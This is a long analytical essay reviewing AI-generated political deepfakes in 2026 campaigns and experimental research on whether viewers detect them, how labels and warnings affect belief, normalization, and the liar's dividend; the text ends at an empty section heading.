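Campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in earlier elections. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May. By 11 October the count had reached 220, and the advertisements had cost $137 million, according to Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). Amos (2026) reported in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* that Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the content. The researchers consider their count too low, but it also includes advertisements that used AI without faking anyone's words or actions. Franz and Ridout (2026) noted in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the advertisements don't disclose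 their use of AI.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second advertisement in which a synthetic Talarico read out the real candidate's old tweets and admired them with invented remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". The words "AI GENERATED" were in a corner of the screen for almost the whole time, but in small, mostly faint letters. Farid told Dale that he hadn't noticed them when he first watched the advertisement. That is only one expert's experience, but it suggests that many ordinary viewers would miss them too.

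The committee's defence was that Talarico had really written the tweets. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) reports that the committee used the same approach in October 2025, when it had a synthetic version of Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speak his real words. Genuine quotations make this kind of fake hard to judge, because a viewer who checks the words will find they are real and may then assume the performance is too.

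In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" with lines about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, found that the song misrepresented him because he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The group's AI advertisements appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, including repeat views by the same person.

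Few viewers probably thought Talarico really sang the song, but some may have believed what it implied about his policies. The reasonable-viewer test doesn't cover misleading implications like that, and it probably shouldn't. Cartoonists have long exaggerated politicians' positions, and a court that punished unfair exaggeration would be judging the political argument.

The advertisements do not seem to have decided the election. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that such advertisements had generally failed to move voters. But an election result is a crude measure of belief. Some voters may have believed the fakes and voted for Talarico anyway, and others may have recognised them but still liked him less. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust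 your own eyes this election*, that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know the scene is synthetic.

### Satire as a defence, and jokes repeated as news

Campaigns also used satire as an excuse. In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement from the Republican campaign for governor, which allegedly lacked the required label for materially deceptive media. The Republican candidate answered that it was satire, Walker reported. These claims alone don't establish whether the advertisement deceived anyone or was a joke. Paxton's campaign prepared the same defence in advance by putting "satire" in small print at the end of the dancing video.

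Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people scroll quickly and mistake parody for real content. She added that people who make fake advertisements are often pleased when viewers believe them. If she is right, the makers may want their ads to be both taken as jokes and believed. By contrast, nobody needed to defend the AI videos that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman.

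News organisations have occasionally repeated jokes as fact. In 2012 the website of China's *People's Daily* reported, with a long gallery of photographs, that *The Onion* had named the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive. This is strong evidence that the editors believed the story, because they had nothing to gain from looking foolish. By contrast, when Governor Greg Abbott posted an apparently AI-made picture of a female version of Talarico during the Texas race, he was mocking Talarico rather than mistaking a joke for fact.

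### How many people believe satirical headlines

Surveys can measure belief more directly. In a six-month study published in 2019, researchers asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans about 120 widely shared false claims, some from deliberate hoaxes and others that had started as satire. They describe the results in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, which Snopes (2019) also carried that August.

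The Babylon Bee, which later challenged the deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, was the source of 23 of the claims. At least 15% of Republicans called each of eight Bee claims "definitely true", including invented quotations from Representative Ilhan Omar. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe the nine claims from *The Onion*, though less often than Republicans believed the Bee's. Almost one Democrat in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

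The survey is a reasonable guide to what happens when people hear a joke second-hand with no mention of its source, but a poor test of whether the Bee's website fools its readers. The researchers asked about the claim and not the article, so a respondent could call it true without having seen the Bee's version. The 15% figure is therefore not the share of the Bee's readers who think its articles are news. The researchers also chose claims that people were already sharing widely, which left out satire that didn't spread, and they counted only respondents who were certain, which left out those who thought a claim was probably true.

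The study covered only written claims and was done years before voice cloning became cheap. Readers have to trust whoever wrote a headline, whereas viewers of a deepfake can feel that they heard the words themselves. Satirical deepfakes could therefore fool a larger share of people, although viewers now also know that such fakes exist. Controlled experiments are a better way to find out.

### How far deepfakes reach

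Famous cases are a biased sample because they leave out fakes that nobody noticed. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, avoided this problem by collecting 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. Their software flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a term they used for any AI-generated image, including art and altered logos. The share that showed a real person in an invented scene must therefore have been smaller.

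The detector also made mistakes. In a check on 1,220 images, it caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If the same rates held for the whole sample, the true share of fakes, p, would satisfy:

0.779p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.059

This gives a true share of about 6.6%. It also implies that about one in eight flagged images was real, because real images were so much more common that even a low error rate produced many false alarms.

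Most of the fakes reached few people. They made up 7.9% of the images on X but received only about 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful fakes received 0.1% of all views. But fabricated images that imitated news or real photographs, which are the most likely to mislead someone, were less common yet drew more views than most other political fakes.

The study's summary describes most of the fakes as benign or non-political, but in the detailed results those two groups together make up 49.4%. An AI model sorted the images, and it could have classed a joke as "benign", which included political satire, or as "defamatory", which included mockery of individuals. The study therefore can't show how many of the fakes were jokes, and it did not measure whether anyone believed them.

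It also excluded reposts and covered only images, so it would have missed the Harris video, the fake Kimmel monologues and much of the loss of labels as people pass jokes on. It did not cover Facebook either. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced a network of 340 Facebook pages that published invented stories in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe for advertising money. The athlete quotations, and probably the fake monologues, are much the same kind of business, which a count of images on X would not detect.

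## How to measure whether viewers were fooled

In an experiment, researchers choose what each person watches and then ask what they believed. People citing these experiments most often quote the percentage of viewers fooled, but that figure can be misleading.

### Why the percentage fooled is not enough

Someone who dismisses every clip as fake will never be fooled, but will also reject every genuine recording. If few viewers are fooled, they may be able to tell real from fake, or they may just trust nothing. To find out which, researchers have to show people real clips as well as fake ones and measure both discernment and response bias. Discernment is how much more often viewers believe real clips than fake ones. Response bias is a viewer's general tendency to say "real" or "fake", whatever the clip.

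A common measure of discernment is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every clip gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being real. Real clips make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the viewer says "real" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

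d′ = z(real clips believed) − z(fake clips believed)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Half becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84, while 40% and 20% become −0.25 and −0.84. The average of the two z values measures response bias, and a positive average means the viewer leans towards believing.

Suppose three people each watch 100 real clips and 100 fake ones.

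| Viewer | Real clips believed | Fake clips believed | Correct answers | d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 40 | 70% | about 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 70% | about 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Cara | 80 | 60 | 60% | about 0.59 | +0.55 |

Ben is fooled half as often as Ann, but he also rejects twice as many real clips. He is more suspicious than she is, but no better at telling real from fake. A public campaign that made everyone like Ann respond as Ben does would halve the number of people fooled without teaching anyone to recognise a fake. Cara believes as many real clips as Ann but 20 more fakes, so she is worse at telling them apart. A d′ of zero would mean that she was guessing.

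### A joke with its ending cut off

In 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama called Donald Trump a crude name. The screen then split to show the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. Two researchers at Loughborough University used the video in an experiment, published in 2020, that is the most direct test of what happens when viewers see a parody without its ending. They showed each of 2,005 British adults, chosen to resemble the population, one of three versions at random, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

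| Version | "Yes" | "Don't know" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, insult only | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| First 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Cutting the reveal made people less sure but no more likely to believe the insult. "Don't know" answers rose by eight or nine points, which is too much to be chance, but the differences in "yes" answers are small enough to be.

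This is only partly reassuring for satirists. The insult was very out of character for Obama, and a more plausible remark might have fooled more people. The 26-second version also opened with the fake Obama warning that enemies could make anyone appear to say anything. Because every participant saw some version of the video, nobody knows how many would have said "yes" without it. Some participants may have assumed that Obama had used the word in private, which could explain why a sixth of those who saw the reveal still said "yes".

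The researchers also found that people who were unsure reported slightly less trust in news on social media. But they did not assign uncertainty at random, and the cut's estimated effect on trust through uncertainty was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The experiment included no real clips, so d′ can't be calculated from it, and the one fake it used is now eight years old.

### How well people spot newer fakes

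Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested much newer fakes. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each, half real and half made with the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each fake had a real counterpart on the same topic, so participants couldn't use the topic to spot the fakes, and nobody saw both. Participants were right 62% of the time and showed almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake". They also overestimated their accuracy. The lowest-scoring quarter had expected to get 59% right but got 45%.

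The design is good, but the clips were silent and showed everyday scenes, so the result may not apply to a video of a politician talking. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) used videos of public figures with sound. Its 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, each judged two real videos and two deepfakes. They did much better than the Americans. They made more mistakes on the deepfakes than on the real videos, but felt just as confident about both. However, Chen and Goh took the videos from public sources such as YouTube, so some participants may already have known which were fake. They also recruited through social media posters and word of mouth, and nearly nine in ten participants were under 31.

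How a fake is made also affects how often viewers detect it. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips. Viewers caught 79% of the fakes that began as a still picture but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. On average, they called 36% of the real clips and 57% of the fakes AI-generated, or just under half of all clips. This suggests a slight lean towards calling clips real, although *Synthetic Realities* concludes the opposite. But viewers called more than half of the real nature footage fake.

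In the table, the d′ for Xue and colleagues is their own figure. The others come from applying the formula to group averages, so they are rougher.

| Test | Real clips believed | Fake clips believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goh | 79% | 28% | 1.40 |
| Xue and colleagues | 63% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all fakes | 64% | 43% | 0.53 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video only | 64% | 57% | 0.18 |

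These numbers depend on the clips as much as on the viewers. A researcher who picks clumsy fakes will get a high d′, so no single figure describes how well people detect deepfakes. The last row is based on only six fakes, but they came from the most advanced of the three generators in that test, and viewers could barely tell them from real footage.

All three tests also told people to look for fakes, an instruction that people scrolling through a feed don't get. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an experiment with older fakes, included viewers who weren't told to look. It reports that people who saw one deepfake among four authentic videos were no more likely to notice anything out of the ordinary than people who saw only authentic ones.

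### What labels do to belief

Labels make people more sceptical of the fakes that carry them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with one of several labels or none. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

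A label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), which compared ten label designs among 911 people, also found no significant change in liking, commenting or sharing. This lack of change isn't necessarily a failure, since a satirist would hope that people still share a labeled joke.

Every image that Wittenberg and colleagues used was both AI-made and misleading, so a label that made people distrust everything would have looked like a success. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing 1,354 people true and false claims, paired with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the claims they illustrated, whether true or false. People also became more likely to believe false claims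 that came with human-made images, which had no label. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only how the image was made.

Labelling some fakes can make unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of them with AI images. In the labelled groups, three of those six carried a label. Labels made those three images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth of that.

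Based on those figures, partial labelling would increase average belief in fakes only if fewer than roughly one fake in six were labelled, assuming the side effect stayed the same size. Platforms labelled about 30% of the test posts in Indicator's 2025 audit, which is above that threshold, but not by much. The side effect would probably shrink as labels became rarer, so the real threshold may be lower.

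None of these experiments tested the label "satire", although California's election laws rely on that word. The word means that the clip shouldn't be taken literally, so it ought to reduce belief more than "AI-generated", which leaves open whether the event happened. It might also do less than expected if viewers have come to see it as an excuse. "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-generated" in the American experiment, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took "manipulated" to mean that the maker intended to mislead, so a satirist could reasonably refuse that label. Researchers could settle how well "satire" works by showing the same comic deepfake with no label, with "satire", with "AI-generated" and with both.

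### Whether a warning stops a clip from persuading

A viewer can accept that a clip is fake and still think worse of the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026). In the first two, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

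In the second experiment, 86% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video. The figure was 47% among people who had first read that this specific video was a deepfake, and 10% among those who couldn't hear the confession. The third experiment used a newer, fully AI-generated fake of a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. The warning reduced the share who believed her confession from 88% to 56%. About half of the viewers who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it.

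One explanation is that information sticks in people's minds after a correction. Another is that the official doesn't exist, so people may treat the video as part of the story and judge the character by it, much as cinema audiences judge a villain by what he does on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, and the 47% figure comes from a group of only 34 people.

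Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the main result with far more people, 1,250 in each of two experiments. A synthetic witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run crash. A warning made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they remained surer than people who had read about the crash and seen no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud, but this and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect. The politician was again fictional, so the more mundane explanation still applies. Viewers saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds, which is much more attention than most labels get.

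Experiments with written messages support the same conclusion. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes one in which short arguments moved support for a policy by 9.74 percentage points on average, whether or not a label attributed them to AI. We can learn little about deepfakes from this, though, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a confession is evidence only if it is real.

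The best evidence in favour of labels concerns memory. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes a study in which 204 people saw labelled real and fake videos of President Biden. Participants later correctly remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the real videos as real. This doesn't contradict the other results, because remembering that a speech was fake is different from ignoring it when judging the speaker.

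False deepfake labels can make viewers doubt real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning on the genuine video cut the share of participants who judged the official guilty based on the video from 90% to 66%. In the third experiment, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Marquart and a co-author found that calling an authentic video misinformation made it less credible and the effect lasted three days. A platform that labels clips automatically should therefore count its false alarms as well as the fakes it misses.

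### What training achieves

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans. Afterwards each person judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones. Written tips, such as checking hands, shadows and lettering, helped significantly, as did the same tips with a picture added to each. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work made no clear difference.

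The study reports the percentages below. The last two columns apply the formulas to them.

| Group | Fakes spotted | Real images believed | d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | +0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | +0.23 |
| Tips with pictures | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | +0.09 |

The illustrated tips raised the share of fakes people spotted by 13 percentage points, mostly because of a change in response bias. People became more suspicious, which would have raised the share by about nine points even if they had become no better at telling real from fake. The written tips improved discernment almost as much as the illustrated tips but increased suspicion less than half as much.

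Geissler and colleagues' test was inconclusive on whether the lessons harmed trust in real images, though they concluded that the lessons did not. For the illustrated tips, the data were consistent with anything from a one-point improvement to a nine-point fall. Two weeks later, the trained groups still scored a little higher on fakes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The lessons also taught people to look for mistakes made by older image generators, such as extra fingers, which newer tools make less often. A broadcaster shouldn't assume that viewers have learned to protect themselves.

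### Testing a clip before release

A broadcaster or regulator can borrow the best parts of these designs. Suppose a comedy programme has made a sketch in which a synthetic prime minister announces a tax on umbrellas. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose the ten seconds that would mislead people most if somebody posted them alone. Make one copy with the label and one without it.
2. Recruit adults from the general public, with quotas for age, sex and region. Fans of the programme know its style, but they are not the only people who will see a repost. Include the accents and communities of the likely audience, because Spearing and colleagues found that British viewers were more easily convinced by a fake with an Indian accent than by one with a British accent.
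3. Assign people at random to five groups. They watch the whole sketch, the labelled extract, the unlabelled extract, a real clip of the prime minister, or nothing. Use several real clips on similar subjects and divide them among the fourth group, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd recording.
4. Ask first what happened in the clip, without mentioning AI. Then ask whether the prime minister has announced a tax on umbrellas, with "don't know" as an option. Only after that ask whether the clip was real, whether it was a joke and what the label said. The group that watched nothing answers only the question about the tax.
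5. Ask everyone for an opinion of the prime minister. A difference from the group that watched nothing would show that the clip had an effect, even on people who knew it was fake.
6. Tell everyone at the end which clips were fake.

Spearing and colleagues calculated that they needed 250 people per group, which would mean 1,250 for the five groups here. With groups of that size, a broadcaster could usually detect a rise in belief from 20% to about 31% but would often miss a smaller one, so finding no difference would not prove that a clip is harmless. If about 15% of people would believe in the tax without seeing the clip, a broadcaster would need roughly 630 people in the unlabelled extract group, and as many in the group that watched nothing, to show that the extract adds less than five percentage points.

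Comparing the groups shows what needs fixing. If 12% of people who watched nothing believe in the tax, 13% after the full sketch, 15% after the labelled extract and 35% after the unlabelled one, the full sketch misleads few viewers, but the extract depends heavily on its label. If the labelled extract also produces 35%, people are missing the label or don't understand it, and their answers about the label's wording should show which. If many people in the fourth group call the real clip fake, a low percentage fooled by the sketch may only mean that these viewers doubt everything.

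The producer should decide what result would be acceptable before seeing the answers, because it's easy to find a reason to air a sketch after spending money on it. If a sketch fails, the producer can move the label to the middle of the picture or put something visibly absurd in every shot, and then test the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.

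## Whether harmless fakes weaken judgement of political ones

Testing a sketch before release shows how people respond to a single viewing. Critics of synthetic entertainment worry more about what they call normalization. They argue that people who see pleasant, consensual fakes every week for months will get used to them and become less wary of a realistic fake about a politician.

The testable claim is that repeatedly watching casual, consensual fakes makes people less sceptical of realistic political fabrications. Showing that many people can't spot a deepfake wouldn't prove this, because they might have been just as bad at it before they watched the harmless ones.

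There are two alternatives to this claim. Watching fakes may teach people to spot them, or it may make people doubt everything, including real footage. The table uses invented percentages to show what each hypothesis would predict if viewers judged a mixture of real and fake political clips.

| Effect of weeks of harmless fakes | Real clips believed | Fake clips believed | Discernment (d′) | Response bias |
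|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 40% | 0.64 | +0.07 |
| Normalization: viewers miss more fakes | 65% | 50% | 0.39 | +0.19 |
| Normalization: viewers trust everything more | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | +0.34 |
| Viewers learn to spot fakes | 65% | 30% | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| Viewers doubt everything | 55% | 30% | 0.65 | −0.20 |

A researcher who measured only discernment might find no effect even if people had become much more trusting or much more suspicious. The effects could also cancel out, for example if people got better at recognising fakes but stopped reading labels.

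### Whether viewers stop noticing labels

Psychologists use the term habituation for people's tendency to stop responding to a warning that they see often and that rarely matters. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites 2014 research by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which repeated, identical warnings quickly lost their effect, and suggests that AI labels are similar. This seems likely to happen with comedy, because a label on a comic sketch rarely tells viewers anything they need to act on. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* predicts, without measuring it, that viewers will tune out common labels.

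There is little evidence about AI labels themselves. *A label does not change behavior* mentions a 2026 study that followed social media users and found that the labels had much less influence on sharing after 18 days. But this finding doesn't show whether the users' beliefs changed.

Habituation to labels also explains only a small part of the normalization claim. People who want to deceive voters rarely label their fakes, so viewers who ignore labels are no more likely to be fooled by them. Ignoring labels is more dangerous when a political fake has one, as with the Senate advertisement that showed a synthetic James Talarico with a faint label.

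Labels could also mislead people who notice them, because someone used to seeing labels on fakes may assume that an unlabelled clip is real. An experiment with Instagram users in Germany found a small effect of this kind. Habituation partly works against this effect, since it leads people to ignore the labels. The worst case would be a viewer who remembers that fakes carry labels but no longer looks for them.

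### Whether realistic fakes stop seeming suspicious

A slightly too smooth voice may still make viewers wonder who made a clip, but it may stop doing so after they have seen 50 harmless sketches with the same smooth voices. The familiar setting of the fake late-night monologues already makes viewers less likely to wonder who made them. An editor told Veltman that the monologues had "a kind of camouflage".

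The most relevant research is on written headlines. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants read news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more and faster mistakes on whichever kind was rarer. Their intuitions behaved like a running estimate of how often headlines were true, and some of that estimate persisted. Orchinik (2024) had proposed in a thesis that believing misinformation may partly be a rational adaptation of this sort.

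If the same thing happens with video, the effect of harmless fakes depends on whether viewers know they are fake. Viewers who never find out that a presenter is synthetic will learn that realistic clips are usually real, and may then believe a political fake more easily, while those who know will learn that such clips are often fake, which should make them warier. Normalization would then be more likely with undisclosed fakes, such as a cloned voice used to fix a presenter's mistakes, than with a series like ITV's that keeps "Deep Fake" on the screen.

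Finding out afterwards that an item was fake, however, can make media seem less credible. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, showed 951 people in Germany a real or fake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants who learned that they had seen a fake rated media as less credible, whatever the format, while the comparison group's ratings didn't fall. A late reveal like the one in *Dispatches* may therefore leave viewers more doubtful of other programmes.

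Two further studies of written material had different results on whether seeing repeated falsehoods changes how people judge later items. Lee and colleagues gave 499 people true and false information about health and science. Those who saw the false items one after another became more likely to call later items false, and judged them more accurately. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 participants. The share didn't change how accurate people thought the headlines were, or how well they told true from false. But people who saw more false headlines trusted the news less and became overconfident in their own judgement.

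None of these experiments found that a mostly false feed made people more gullible, which counts against normalization. However, a false headline is meant to be believed, unlike a comedy sketch, and viewers may treat the sketch as comedy and draw no conclusion about the news from it. According to a research summary by AlgoSoc, AI labels don't significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light material such as funny videos, but do make news and political content seem less credible. People apparently apply different standards to entertainment and political content, which would limit how much entertainment affects their judgement of politics in either direction.

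### Whether repetition makes fakes believable

People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, even if it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a survey of 8,070 people in eight countries that suggests the same effect occurs with deepfakes. In one viral fake, Kim Kardashian appeared to admit that she manipulated people online for money. Respondents who had already seen the clip on social media were more likely to believe the claim. The pattern was the same for fakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise.

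But the researchers didn't choose who had already seen the clips. People who see many viral fakes may be more credulous to begin with, or may follow accounts that present fakes as real.

An experiment that did control exposure found no such effect on belief. In 2021 the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and his colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a real political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that seeing it twice damaged her reputation more but didn't make the video more believable. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. Most people doubted the fake speeches because they were so out of character, and repetition might increase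 belief in a more plausible fake.

The illusory truth effect depends on repeating the same claim, so even a strong effect would be little evidence that harmless deepfakes normalize political ones. Watching a synthetic Idris Elba argue about a garden in 20 different sketches doesn't make anyone more familiar with a false story about a senator.

### Whether practice makes people better at spotting fakes

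In psychology, inoculation means showing people a weak or openly explained example of a trick so that they can resist a stronger one later. A labelled comic deepfake could work this way, particularly if the actor reveals their own face at the end.

Deliberately teaching people about deepfakes sometimes helps. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that information about deepfakes only sometimes reduced the deepfakes' effects, and then only somewhat.

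Practice without teaching has helped less. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, people got no better at telling real videos from fakes over ten attempts. When Geissler and colleagues told participants after each guess whether they were right, it made no clear difference either. People watching a comedy get even less practice, since nobody asks them to guess or corrects them. Months of viewing might still teach something that ten attempts don't, but learning to notice when a face swap slips is little help in spotting a clip generated from a written description.

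### Warnings that made people doubt real videos

The best experimental evidence for general doubt comes from research on warnings. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. Some participants saw a video with a message above it, which said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes that could make people appear to say things they had never said. The message didn't say that the video itself was fake.

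In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, so it made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

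The second experiment used a real 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning, a true but vague statement about technology, raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also cut the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

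This is good evidence about warnings but weaker evidence about entertainment, because participants read an alarming message immediately before a single video, and people watching a celebrity spoof get no such message. Ternovski and colleagues also pointed out that political deepfakes were still uncommon, and that people who saw more of them might react less strongly to warnings. On this evidence, a programme that fools viewers in order to warn them, as Channel 4's did, is more likely to make them doubt real footage than one meant only to amuse.

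### What doubt is worth to a politician

General doubt about whether recordings are real helps anyone who wants to deny a genuine one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. In January 2021, for example, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured how much politicians gain by dismissing true stories as misinformation, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician's scandal, then saw either no response or a false claim that the story was misinformation. Some of these claims stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents.

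Both kinds of false denial worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a false denial. The denials mostly failed against video, where only one of four comparisons showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for a denial that blamed opponents. False denials generally didn't reduce people's trust in the media.

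The denial worked against video only once, in November 2022, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. Greater awareness might have made the denial more believable. But the later experiment also took place just after an election and used a different survey company, so Schiff and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

A more recent experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a large dividend for video. Its 182 participants, all in Germany and most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. The politicians who lied scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability, while those who apologised scored 2.97 and 3.01.

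Comparing the lie with an apology may overstate how well the lie works. Someone who apologises for a drunken speech has confirmed that he was drunk, so part of the lie's advantage could come from the damage done by confessing. In the statistical analysis by Grohmann and colleagues, only about a sixth of the advantage came from people thinking the video was fake. The experiment had no group that read no statement, so it can't show how much the lie itself gained or establish that video has become easier to deny since 2022.

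Barari, Lucas and Munger found that viewers often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A test of whether people doubt footage in general therefore needs clips that embarrass politicians from both parties.

### How people judged two recordings in Sudan

Most of these experiments took place in rich countries at peace. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) examined how people responded to two recordings during the civil war in Sudan, where few people trust the media.

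The first recording was a fake, posted in March 2024 by an Israeli news presenter who said it was a conversation in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, planned an attack on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. But only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrustful comments concerned AI. Another 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives, and in 16.4% the commenter accepted the recording but disputed his interpretation of it.

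The second recording, a leaked conversation, was genuine, but in July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had made it. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it, so he got almost no liar's dividend. Some people argued that AI couldn't yet produce overlapping voices with satnav directions in the background. This argument was sensible in 2023 but gets weaker as the tools improve.

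Most commenters reached the right answer both times, but for different reasons. Distrust of the person posting was the most common reason for rejecting the fake. It made up only 16.4% of the reasons for rejecting Ardol's claim, behind disbelief that AI had made the recording (35.2%) and calls for him to stand by his words (23.4%). Mohamed concluded that people in both cases relied more on context and existing beliefs than on lasting skill at detecting AI. If most viewers judge political clips this way, harmless fakes may have little effect on their judgement. However, popular comments aren't a representative sample of viewers' opinions, and Mohamed warned against inferring beliefs from them. The two posts also don't show what either group of commenters had watched before.

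### How strong the indirect evidence is

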